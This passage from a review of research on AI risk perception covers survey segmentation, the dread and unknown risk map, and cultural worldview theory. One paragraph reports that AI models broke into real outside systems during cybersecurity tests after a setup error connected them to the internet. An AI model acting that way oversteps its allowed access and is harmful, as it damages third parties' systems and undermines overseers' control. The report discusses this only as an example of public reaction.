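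Even scientists in opposite segments held fairly similar views on policy. Asked whether advancing AI quickly was more important than protecting society from its unknown risks, positive scientists averaged 2.70 on a five-point scale, ambivalent ones 2.29 and skeptics 1.83, so all three groups leaned toward protection. Large majorities of each (71%, 78% and 82%) wanted citizens to have a say in AI regulation. Skeptics were the most liberal segment, but a model that included political ideology, beliefs about science, news habits, research field, age and gender explained only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk and 12% in perceived benefit.

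### Four classes or four slices of one scale

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 of the 5,410 American adults whom Pew surveyed in August 2024. The sorting used six questions about concern over specific harms: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and lost jobs. It also used three questions about whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it to make important decisions, and whether they thought regulation had gone far enough.

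Rafe and colleagues fitted models with one to seven classes. BIC fell with each added class, from 114,064 with one to 97,584 with seven, so it never reached a minimum that would identify the best number. They chose four classes partly because the improvements were shrinking. The fourth class lowered BIC by 1,128 points and the fifth by only 686. The four-class model had an entropy of 0.82, just above the usual threshold for clear classification. The five-class model had slightly higher entropy, but one of its classes contained only 1.5% of respondents.

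Moving from one class to two produced 63% of the total fall in BIC. The same pattern appears when people differ only in degree, because cutting a continuum in half captures more of the variation than any later cut, so the large first drop is not a sign of two separate camps.

| Class | Share | Answers to the six questions about harms | Trust in AI for important decisions | Say regulation has not gone far enough |
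|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | 46–63% "not at all" or "not too concerned" | 38% trust it | Evenly divided |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | 54–76% "somewhat concerned" | 46% distrust it | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | 48–59% "very concerned" | 68% distrust it | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | 74–94% "extremely concerned" | 79% distrust it | 67% |

The name "AI Ambivalent" is misleading, because this is the least concerned class and 44% of its members were more excited than concerned. The nine questions did not cover specific benefits, so they could not identify people who expect both high benefits and high risks. The other classes may include such people, since even in Extreme Alarm more than a quarter of members did not say they were more concerned than excited.

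Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans form qualitatively distinct groups rather than varying along a single continuum, but their results fit a continuum at least as well. A class that is more worried about one of the six harms is also more worried about the other five. No class is unusually worried about jobs but relaxed about privacy, for example. The classes also closely match the answer options, from "not too concerned" through "somewhat" and "very" to "extremely". Rafe and colleagues did not fit a continuum model to the same answers, which would have been the obvious check.

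Another sign of slicing is that answers remained related within the classes, where the model assumes they are independent. Rafe and colleagues found this in 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. They attribute it to shared answer formats, since the six questions about harms use one format and the other three belong to a separate block. But the six questions form only 15 pairs and the other three form only three, for a total of 18, so at least eight of the 26 pairs must combine a question about harms with one from the other block. Shared answer formats would not explain those pairs, but a general level of worry that varies within each class would.

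People in the two most worried classes also rated speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as bigger local problems than people in the other two classes did. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence that worldviews shape worry about both AI and dangerous driving, though the only part of worldview they measured was political ideology. A general tendency to worry, or to choose strong answers, could produce the same result.

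One result departs from the simple ordering. On a four-point scale where higher scores mean that humans drive better than AI, Moderate Skeptics averaged 2.64, ahead of Concerned Pragmatists (2.47), Extreme Alarm (2.42) and the least concerned class (2.32). Rafe and colleagues suggest that distrust of AI explains this better than concern does. But in their own data, Moderate Skeptics distrusted AI less than either of the two more worried classes, which counts against that explanation. The differences are also small, so they are weak evidence of separate kinds of people.

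The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in *Latent Profiles of Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Applications*, which divides 590 nurses in traditional Chinese medicine into low, middle and high profiles. BIC was still falling at five profiles, and one of the two statistical tests did not support adding the third. Entropy was very high, at 0.94, but this shows only that the model separated the profiles clearly, not that the nurses belonged to natural groups.

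### What party, ideology, age and education predict

Personal characteristics poorly predicted which of the four classes an American belonged to. Rafe and colleagues found that a model with ten such characteristics fitted only slightly better than one without them (pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means no improvement).

Being a Republican rather than a Democrat multiplied the odds of belonging to Extreme Alarm, as opposed to Concerned Pragmatists, by 1.20. If 40 out of 100 Democrats in those two classes belonged to Extreme Alarm, about 44 out of 100 Republicans would. Each step toward conservatism on a five-point scale, however, multiplied the same odds by 0.90. For a Republican two steps to the right of a Democrat, the two effects nearly cancel out (1.20 × 0.90² = 0.97).

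The evidence for a gap between the two main parties is thin, although Rafe and colleagues describe "nascent but detectable partisan structuring". The 95% confidence interval for the estimate for Republicans runs from 1.00 to 1.45, and the model produced 54 such estimates, so chance alone could make two or three of them appear significant. The clearest political result was that people who leaned toward neither party had about twice the odds that Democrats had of being Moderate Skeptics rather than Concerned Pragmatists.

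Adults aged 65 and over were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in either extreme class. Relative to being Concerned Pragmatists, their odds of being in the least concerned class were about half as high, and their odds of being in Extreme Alarm were 30% lower. These differences would partly cancel out in an average. Education did not detectably predict class membership, but men had about twice the odds of women of being in the least concerned class.

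Rafe and colleagues also sorted Republicans and Democrats separately and got similar classes in both parties. The average similarity was 0.96, where 1 means identical profiles, though the lowest value was 0.79. Consolidation was therefore low in these data, and every level of concern included both Republicans and Democrats.

### Whether the same groups appear elsewhere

Stone (2026) writes in *The UK AI Compass* that "you do not find two camps" in public attitudes toward AI. The report draws on a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, which included extra respondents from ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies. It used latent class analysis, among other methods, to identify six "mindsets", which reflect people's concern and excitement about AI, their trust, their sense of its pace and their views on who will gain. Stone's organization, Diffusion, had already surveyed 1,400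 adults in California in April and May 2025. Its *California AI Compass* reports five mindsets from cluster analysis, a related way of grouping similar respondents.

| Mindset | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 16.3% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 12.8% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 16.3% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 19.5% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | – |
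| Disengaged Traditionalists | – | 24.1% |
| Uncertain Middle | – | 11.1% |

Groups with the same name differ between the United Kingdom and California more than natural groups should. In the United Kingdom, Pragmatic Skeptics are the most highly educated group, and 82% have used AI. In California, more than two-thirds of them have no college degree, and 58% have used a popular chatbot. Hopeful Regulators in California are mostly excited about AI (68%), while those in the United Kingdom are split almost evenly between excitement and concern.

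The British mindsets still differ in more than their level of worry. More than 80% of Market Optimists, Hopeful Regulators and Pragmatic Skeptics have used AI, yet the share who are concerned ranges from 27% to 81% across the three. Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators are relatively positive about AI but disagree about how much the government should control it. These differences make the mindsets more than divisions of a single scale, but they don't show that the mindsets have sharp boundaries.

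Stone says that the mindsets predict policy views better than any demographic characteristic does. This is partly circular, because respondents were sorted into mindsets partly by their concern about AI, which also affects what they want the government to do about it. Voting intention is a fairer test. Alarmed Populists, the most worried mindset with 97% concerned, were split between parties, with 25% intending to vote for Reform UK, on the populist right, and 28% for the Greens, on the left. Respondents also broadly agreed on policy, with 85% wanting stronger laws to make AI safe and even most Market Optimists supporting stronger government powers.

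*Between Trust and Anxiety* (Balazka, Bucchi and Rubin, 2026) used latent class analysis to sort respondents to a representative 2025 survey of 502 people in Emilia-Romagna, a region in northern Italy, into four profiles: techno-ambivalent, techno-optimist, techno-skeptic and techno-phobic. Trust in science predicted optimism more strongly than scientific knowledge or exposure to content about AI did. Among people with little trust in science, those who had seen more about AI were more likely to be techno-phobic, but this link disappeared among people with high trust.

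That finding may mean that coverage of AI frightens people who distrust scientists. But anxious people may also seek out more coverage, and a single survey can't distinguish the two explanations. The 502 respondents were divided among four profiles and then by trust, so some comparisons probably involve only a few dozen people. The study provides better evidence that ambivalence exists outside the United States than it does about what causes fear.

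### What these studies leave open about catastrophic risk

Most of these surveys covered everyday harms and benefits. None of Rafe and colleagues' nine questions mentions extinction or loss of human control. The closest items in Bao and colleagues' list are threats to personal liberties and a change in what it means to be human. Someone in Extreme Alarm may therefore be very afraid of impersonation and identity theft but regard extinction as science fiction. A scientist in the positive segment may expect AI to make society freer and more equal and still see a small chance that it kills everyone.

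In Grace and colleagues' survey, many of the optimistic researchers also saw some chance of an extremely bad outcome, which suggests that ambivalence extends to catastrophe. But the survey did not sort respondents into groups, so it can't show how such views combine with opinions about jobs, bias or regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* does divide its audience into groups, but to find out who responds to which message.

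The British survey did ask about AI taking control of nuclear weapons and creating biological weapons. At least a third of respondents were extremely concerned about the nuclear danger, but Stone found that people considered both dangers less likely than risks such as lost privacy. Diffusion reports the same pattern in California. For catastrophic risk, the choice of question could therefore change which segment a person falls into. Someone who is extremely concerned about AI-controlled nuclear weapons but thinks them very unlikely would look alarmed in a study that measures concern, like that of Rafe and colleagues, and relaxed in one that measures likelihood, like that of Bao and colleagues.

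## Dread and unknown risk

Sorting people into segments shows who worries about AI, but not why some dangers worry people more than others. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1970s using the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many characteristics. They wanted to know, for example, why nuclear power felt less safe than cars, which killed and injured far more people. They concluded that people respond to how dreadful and how unfamiliar a danger seems, as well as to how many people it kills.

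This theory is mainly about differences between hazards, and a technology that might escape human control and kill everyone seems to fit it perfectly. But the two-camp claim is about differences between people, which the theory may explain poorly even if it explains differences between hazards well.

### How psychologists map hazards

In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to use the risks society already tolerates to infer how much risk it accepts. He concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted his assumptions, so for their 1978 study they directly questioned 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organization.

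*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a 2013 replication that followed the original procedure as closely as possible. Participants judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some judged only risk, giving 10 to the least risky item and scoring the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Others judged benefit in the same way. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine characteristics, using seven-point scales. One scale ran from risks people take voluntarily to risks they take involuntarily, and another from risks people can think about calmly to risks they dread "on the level of a gut reaction".

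The researchers then averaged the ratings across people, which gave each hazard nine average ratings. Many of these were correlated. For instance, hazards that seemed voluntary also tended to seem controllable and well known. Factor analysis uses such correlations to replace many characteristics with a few underlying dimensions, or factors. The first factor is the weighted sum of the characteristics that captures as much of the variation among hazards as possible. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and is uncorrelated with the first. A characteristic's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

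| Characteristic | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed in effect | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
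| Kills many people at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The names "dread risk" and "unknown risk" fit the 2013 results better than the original 1978 results. In 1978, dread loaded slightly more on the unknown factor than on the dread factor, and the researchers called the two factors "technological risk" and "severity", respectively. Later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), adopted the current names and divided the characteristics more cleanly between the factors. Dread risk covers lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, felt dread and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covers hazards that are unobservable, new, delayed in effect and unknown to science or to the people exposed.

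The 2013 sample, 75 Americans recruited online, ranked the hazards by risk much as the League members had 35 years earlier (a rank correlation of 0.83). The two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 80% in 1978. Both samples were too small to compare the loadings statistically.

Hazards can be placed on a map by their scores for dread and unknown risk. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes a larger map based on 18 characteristics. Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology scored high on both factors. Microwave ovens and water chlorination scored high only on unknown risk, and nerve gas and large dams only on dread. Cars, bicycles and power mowers scored low on both.

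| Hazard | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Fatal | Delayed | Unknown to those exposed | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.97 | 5.28 | 5.71 | 4.39 | 3.59 | 64 |
| Commercial aviation | 6.00 | 4.49 | 5.57 | 2.36 | 2.63 | 34 |
| Handguns | 4.04 | 4.36 | 5.53 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 77 |
| Motor vehicles | 4.10 | 2.56 | 4.68 | 2.23 | 2.14 | 50 |
| Vaccinations | 2.56 | 2.57 | 3.28 | 5.18 | 4.27 | 20 |
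| Food coloring | 2.56 | 2.06 | 2.60 | 5.65 | 5.04 | 17 |
| Bicycles | 2.33 | 1.61 | 3.42 | 3.14 | 2.22 | 20 |

Dread alone doesn't determine how risky people think something is, since they dreaded flying much more than driving but thought driving riskier. Nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, though people still dreaded it. If AI followed the same path, it would seem less mysterious as people became familiar with it, but no less frightening.

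Slovic and colleagues found that dread risk was the factor most closely related to how risky a hazard seemed and how strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. In their data from 95 laypeople, a hazard's average dread rating correlated 0.68 with its average perceived risk, and perceived risk correlated 0.81 with the wish to see the risk reduced. In a 2013 replication, however, hazards rated higher on unknown risk seemed less risky once dread was taken into account. It is therefore doubtful that novelty alone explains fear of AI.

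The link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it also failed to replicate. In 1978 the correlation was 0.75 in one group and 0.66 in the other, but in 2013 it was 0.19 and 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet the average participant wanted almost no change in that risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber take this to mean that people found the current level acceptable. The same average could also result from a mix of people who want guns to be much safer and people who would accept more risk.

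### Why the map can't explain disagreement

Every point on the map is an average over people, so the map leaves out their disagreement by design. In an invented example of how much this matters, four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7, first for dread and then for risk.

| Person | Bicycles (dread, risk) | Cars (dread, risk) | AI (dread, risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Ben | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 |
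| Carla | 3, 1 | 5, 3 | 7, 5 |
| Dev | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |
| Average | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |

The average ratings for the three hazards lie on a straight line, so dread and risk have a correlation of 1 across hazards. Each person's own ratings also lie on a straight line. But for any single hazard, the correlation across the four people is zero. For example, Carla dreads AI more than Ben does but considers it less risky. Dread explains why all four consider AI riskier than cars, but it can't explain why Ben rates AI's risk at 7 and Ana at 5. Pooling all 12 pairs of ratings would give a correlation of 0.73, entirely because of differences between hazards.

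Slovic and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they reanalyzed their own data. Dread and perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 across hazards, but an average of only 0.19 across people judging the same hazard, which reduces the shared variation from 46% to 4%. Even for nuclear power, the most controversial technology on the list, the correlation across people was only 0.24. Beliefs about how likely a nuclear accident was to be fatal correlated slightly more strongly with perceived risk, at 0.37.

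Dread doesn't help much to predict how risky someone thinks a technology is, but perceived risk helps to predict what that person wants done about it. People who thought a hazard was riskier than other people did also tended to want its risk reduced, with an average correlation of 0.43, and 0.58 for nuclear power.

Slovic and colleagues give several reasons why correlations between people might be too low. Careless answers obscure real relationships, and averaging removes much of that noise. People also use rating scales differently, and some avoid the extremes whatever they believe. And if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do, even if dread is why they all consider it risky.

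Gardner and colleagues tried to solve this last problem in 1982 by seeking out people who disagreed about nuclear power. Their 367 respondents included members of the Sierra Club (an environmental group), carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. When they compared people, they found many of the same relationships that earlier studies had found when comparing hazards. But including opposed groups can make beliefs look more closely connected than they are in the general population, as a handful of safety researchers may have done in Field's survey of AI experts. Slovic and colleagues describe their reanalysis as only "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

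Participants in the 2013 replication also disagreed considerably about which hazards were riskiest. The published measure of agreement implies that the rankings of two randomly chosen participants would correlate at about 0.35. The map of averages is still stable because individual differences largely cancel out when researchers average dozens of answers.

### Other criticism of the theory

A correlation between dread and perceived risk doesn't show which causes the other. Lennart Sjöberg, a critic of the psychometric approach, studied opinion on nuclear waste. According to Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, he concluded that attitudes and moral values shaped perceived risk more than cognitive factors did. If so, people who oppose nuclear power on principle may call it dreadful and catastrophic because they oppose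 it. Similarly, people who dislike AI companies could describe AI as dangerous because of that dislike.

The researchers' choice of characteristics also affects the results. When Earle and Lindell asked open-ended questions about industrial hazards, nobody mentioned future generations, although people had expressed concern about them when a questionnaire raised the subject. An AI survey that asks about humanity's long-term future could likewise record a concern that few respondents had before they read the question.

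Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, instead of having them rate each hazard on a fixed list of characteristics, and got a different map. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, though its ratings on the usual characteristics were very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky speculated that nuclear power might frighten people partly because it resembles nuclear war. AI might similarly frighten people partly because it resembles robots in films. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, cite a British survey in which a quarter of people equated AI with robots.

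Social scientists objected that the theory treats fear as something that happens in individual minds. Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that social processes determine which risks a society fears, an idea that led to explanations based on people's worldviews. Otway and Thomas thought that disputes over risk were really about whether institutions had the right to decide and who would bear the burdens.

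Slovic and colleagues replied that understanding how people think about risk is useful for policy even if it can't resolve every question, but accepted that there is "no universal cognitive map". Slovic later helped develop a broader framework, which Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. It combines technical assessments of risk with psychological, social and cultural explanations of why events that experts consider minor can cause great public concern.

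### What researchers have measured for AI

Brauner and colleagues adapted the psychometric approach to AI by asking 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios. Each scenario described something AI might do or be within 10 years, such as "improves our health" or "destroys humanity". To keep the survey short, each person rated only 15 scenarios, chosen at random. They judged how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

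On average, the public saw more risk than experts (35 versus 19) and less benefit (−5 versus 15). The table shows average ratings for three extreme scenarios and three others.

| In 10 years, AI … | Likelihood: experts / public | Risk: experts / public | Value: experts / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
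| considers humans as a threat | −47 / −12 | 23 / 39 | −78 / −43 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −92 / −66 |
| supervises our private life | 61 / 56 | 65 / 67 | −67 / −51 |
| improves our health | 69 / 20 | −19 / 5 | 56 / 24 |

The public considered the extreme scenarios much more likely than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute found the reverse for large AI accidents, which the public thought less likely than experts did. However, the German survey had no neutral option, so people with no idea whether AI would destroy humanity had to choose one of the two middle answers, scored −20 and 20. Their answers may have strongly influenced the public's average of −20.

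Both groups rated the destruction of humanity as less risky than AI supervising their private lives. This makes sense if people take likelihood into account when they judge risk. The value ratings are much harder to explain, because people were asked to assume that the scenario came true. The public rated the destruction of humanity at −43, less negative than criminal misuse at −66. An average of −43 means that at least 28% of the people who rated the scenario did not choose the most negative answer.

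Some respondents may have misread the scale or refused to take the scenario seriously. Converse's warning about people who answer without having an opinion seems to apply here. The experts' answers are more plausible, but only about 25 experts rated each scenario. The expert sample also included people who reported only basic knowledge of AI.

Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does when judging AI overall. They calculated the weights in two ways, so the distinction between people and hazards applies here too. In the table, each weight is the expected change in value for a one-point increase in risk or benefit, with the other held constant.

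| Comparison | Group | Weight on risk | Weight on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | Experts | −0.20 | 0.62 |
| Between people | Public | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| Between scenarios | Experts | −0.48 | 0.80 |
| Between scenarios | Public | −0.50 | 0.71 |

The comparison between people supports their conclusion. Experts who saw more risk than other experts were only slightly more negative about AI, while the same difference in perceived risk among members of the public went with a larger difference in attitude. But when the researchers compared scenarios, both groups rated the riskier ones lower by almost the same amount, so it would be misleading to say that experts simply care less about risk. An earlier analysis of the public's answers, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), also found no significant relation between how likely people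 thought a scenario was and how positively they rated it.

Kieslich and colleagues developed a scale for how threatening people find AI and tested it on 891 Germans. They asked about AI that recognizes patterns, makes predictions, recommends actions or makes decisions itself, in loans, hiring and medicine. People saw little threat in medical AI that recommended a treatment but more in AI that chose one on its own. This fits the idea that lack of control contributes to dread, though the comparison is between uses of AI rather than between people.

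With their earlier scale of fear of robots and AI, Liang and Lee found heightened fear in about a quarter of Americans. Kieslich and colleagues criticize the scale for combining robots with AI, and general fears with fears about jobs. Both scales predate ChatGPT, and neither focuses on catastrophe.

*人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (谷辺 [Tanibe], 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people in Japan about the risks of AI. Of six risks, respondents most often expected that AI would create dangers nobody had foreseen, with 65.8% expecting this. Tanibe connects this result to unknown risk. The statement is also easy to accept because it names no particular danger.

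In this survey, people who felt that AI was a familiar part of their lives were less likely to expect unforeseen risks, while those with more scientific knowledge were more likely to. These relationships were weak, and all 12 personal characteristics and beliefs together explained only 11% of the variation. The results are still evidence against the assumption that people fear unforeseen dangers from AI because they know little about science.

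None of these studies measured perceptions of AI on the full list of characteristics behind the map, so they can't show where catastrophic AI risk belongs on it. It would probably fall near nuclear reactor accidents, because a loss of control over AI would be involuntary, uncontrollable, new and potentially fatal to huge numbers of people. But this is a guess based on the nature of the danger, and the map is based on how people perceive risks. Tanibe's respondents viewed AI more favorably than nuclear power.

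Different kinds of AI may also need separate positions on the scales of dread and unknown risk. X-rays and nuclear power both expose people to radiation, yet in 2013 X-rays scored 2.01 for killing many people at once and nuclear power scored 5.97. The scores for a chatbot and a superintelligent system could be just as far apart.

### Why people who see benefits tend to see less risk

The more useful people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to judge it, an inverse relation that Alhakami and Slovic described in 1994. In reality, though, risk and benefit often go together. Powerful medicines have dangerous side effects, and an AI capable of curing diseases might also help someone to create one.

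Brauner and colleagues found the same pattern for AI. A person's average ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people adjust one judgment to fit the other because mixed feelings are uncomfortable. Chance probably strengthened the correlation, since someone who happened to get mostly unpleasant scenarios would report high risks and low benefits whatever they thought of AI in general.

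The two ratings were also negatively correlated across scenarios among the public (−0.52), but this may reflect the choice of scenarios. "Improves our health" and "destroys humanity" describe outcomes that are already good or bad. The 1978 and 2013 studies asked about activities that can have both good and bad outcomes, such as surgery, and found no clear relation between average risk and average benefit across the 30 hazards.

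The inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit doesn't describe everyone, and even a strong one wouldn't show that people form two camps. In 1983 Tiemann and Tiemann sorted people by how they judged a set of hazards and found four orientations. "Polarized" people saw beneficial activities as safe and risky ones as useless. "Trade-off oriented" people saw some activities as both very risky and very beneficial. Of the other two groups, one focused mainly on benefits and the other mainly on risks.

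The trade-off group resembles Bao's ambivalent AI scientists. Such views are more common among people who work on AI than among the public, which fits the weaker correlation among Brauner's experts.

### Accidents as signals

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths, but it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and less use of reactors around the world. Slovic and colleagues explained this reaction by arguing that an accident can cause great alarm if people take it as a signal that a technology is more dangerous or less well understood than they had thought. Some analysts estimate the social cost of an accident from deaths alone, often giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Such estimates can be badly wrong because they leave out the effects of this alarm.

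They tested the idea by asking 21 women to rate 10 imaginary accidents. In one, a bus skidded on ice and 27 people died. This was terrible but revealed nothing new about buses. In another, a partial meltdown at a nuclear reactor killed one person and released radiation inside the plant. The number of deaths largely determined how much grief participants attributed to an accident. But how worried they would be, and how much effort they thought should go into preventing a repeat, depended more on how much the accident revealed about future danger.

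In a second study, 78 students rated 30 hazards by how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning. These ratings correlated 0.58 with a hazard's dread score and 0.71 with its unknown-risk score. Together, the two scores predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.92. Unknown risk therefore matters more for how people react to an accident than for how risky they think a hazard is beforehand.

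Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. If the public sees advanced AI as both dreaded and poorly understood, the theory predicts a strong reaction to the break-ins even if they did little damage, because they suggest that safeguards around AI can fail and that something similar could happen again.

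Some people may still see the incidents as an ordinary mistake by the testers, more like the bus accident on ice than the reactor accident. Others may be reassured that the company found and disclosed them. The correlation of 0.92 is across hazards rather than people, so it does little to predict who will react in which way.

Existing polls don't show whether the disclosures changed opinion. The June 2026 poll that Jain presents came before them and Quinnipiac's September poll came after, but the first measured likelihood and the second measured concern. Repeating the June question with a similar sample of voters would have given a much better measure of any change, though other news from those months could also have affected the answers.

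## Cultural worldviews and risk perception

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people tend to see danger in behavior that threatens the kind of society they want. Their theory offers an explanation for why two people draw different conclusions from the same AI incident, which the map of dread and unknown risk can't explain. If their theory is right, opinion on AI risk could follow old social divisions that have little to do with AI.

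### Two dimensions and four ways of life

In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the law professor Dan Kahan reduces the theory to two claims. First, certain beliefs about danger support certain ways of life, because people who believe a behavior harms everyone have a reason to restrict it and to blame those who engage in it. Second, people tend to adopt the beliefs that support their own way of life.

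Douglas described ways of life on two dimensions, "group" and "grid". Group is how much people depend on one another. People in a low-group way of life compete and fend for themselves, while those in a high-group one share many activities and value solidarity. Grid is how far fixed ranks and roles determine what a person may do. In a high-grid way of life, positions depend on sex, age, family or office, while in a low-grid one any role is open to anyone.

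| Way of life | Group | Grid | Predicted view of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Strong | High | Trusts experts and officials to manage technology; fears disorder |
| Egalitarianism | Strong | Low | Fears industry and technology as sources of inequality |
| Individualism | Weak | Low | Plays down industrial risks; fears restrictions on business |
| Fatalism | Weak | High | Sees little point in trying to prevent harm |

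Pollution was the standard example. An individualist who accepts that factories are poisoning a river has to accept limits on factories, and a hierarchist has to accept that the people in charge have failed. An egalitarian who already thinks big business is unjust gains another reason to restrict it. The theory predicts who will believe that the factories are poisoning the river, but it can't be used to determine whether they are.

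### From ways of life to survey questions

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, published the first survey tests in the early 1990s, using a separate scale for each way of life. Later researchers often found that the statements within a scale correlated poorly. Many people also scored high on rival scales. Researchers can't use the theory to predict which risks a person will fear if that person counts as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

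Kahan's alternative, cultural cognition, uses two continuous scales. One runs from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to solidarity, which he calls communitarianism. Respondents say how far they agree with statements like these:

| End of scale | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." |
| Egalitarian | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
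| Individualist | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." |
| Communitarian | "Sometimes government needs to make laws that keep people from hurting themselves." |

Each person gets one position on a scale from hierarchy to egalitarianism and one on a scale from individualism to communitarianism, so nobody can be at both ends of either scale. Researchers often split the scales near the middle to create four types, such as "hierarchical individualists" and "egalitarian communitarians". Because the scales are continuous, a difference between the types' averages doesn't show that people form separate camps.

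The four types also don't quite match Douglas's ways of life. Kahan puts hierarchical individualists where she put fatalists. His example is a cowboy who resents outside interference with his ranch but expects everyone on it to know their place. Kahan says he never understood why weak group ties and a strong hierarchy should produce fatalism. The change matters because his theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will be the most dismissive of environmental risks.

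Kahan also replaced Douglas and Wildavsky's explanation with a psychological one. They had argued that people hold beliefs about risk because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Critics of such arguments say they treat a group's needs as though they could cause its members' thoughts. In Kahan's account, people who contradict their friends and colleagues on a sensitive subject may lose their respect, so people unconsciously adopt the beliefs of their group, which he calls identity-protective cognition. They also accept welcome evidence more readily than unwelcome evidence, and different groups draw different lessons from the same event. After a school shooting, for example, some people become more worried about guns and others about laws that stop citizens from carrying them.

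This approach helps explain the "white male effect", the tendency of white men to rate many risks lower than women and minorities do. In a national sample of 1,800 Americans, Kahan and his collaborators found that extreme skepticism among hierarchical white men accounted for the gender gap in environmental concern. The racial gap disappeared once they took worldviews into account. They had predicted this, reasoning that such men gain status from positions in industry and government and so have the most to lose if people blame those institutions.

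### Balanced information about an unfamiliar technology

A correlation between worldviews and fear of pollution could simply reflect decades of political argument. In December 2006, Kahan, Braman and colleagues ran an experiment to see how opinion forms on a newer subject, nanotechnology (*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 2008). Nanotechnology is the making of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, and more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Among those who had heard more, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Some researchers therefore expected the public to grow more favorable as it learned more.

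About 1,500 people read only a brief, neutral description. Another 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits, such as better medical treatment and cheaper energy, and a paragraph on risks, such as harm from inhaling particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a four-point scale, where higher scores mean a more favorable view.

| Type | Description only | Balanced information | Difference |
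|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Balanced information hardly changed the overall average, but it moved the opinions of hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians in opposite directions. The two groups had similar opinions without the information and were 0.24 points apart with it.

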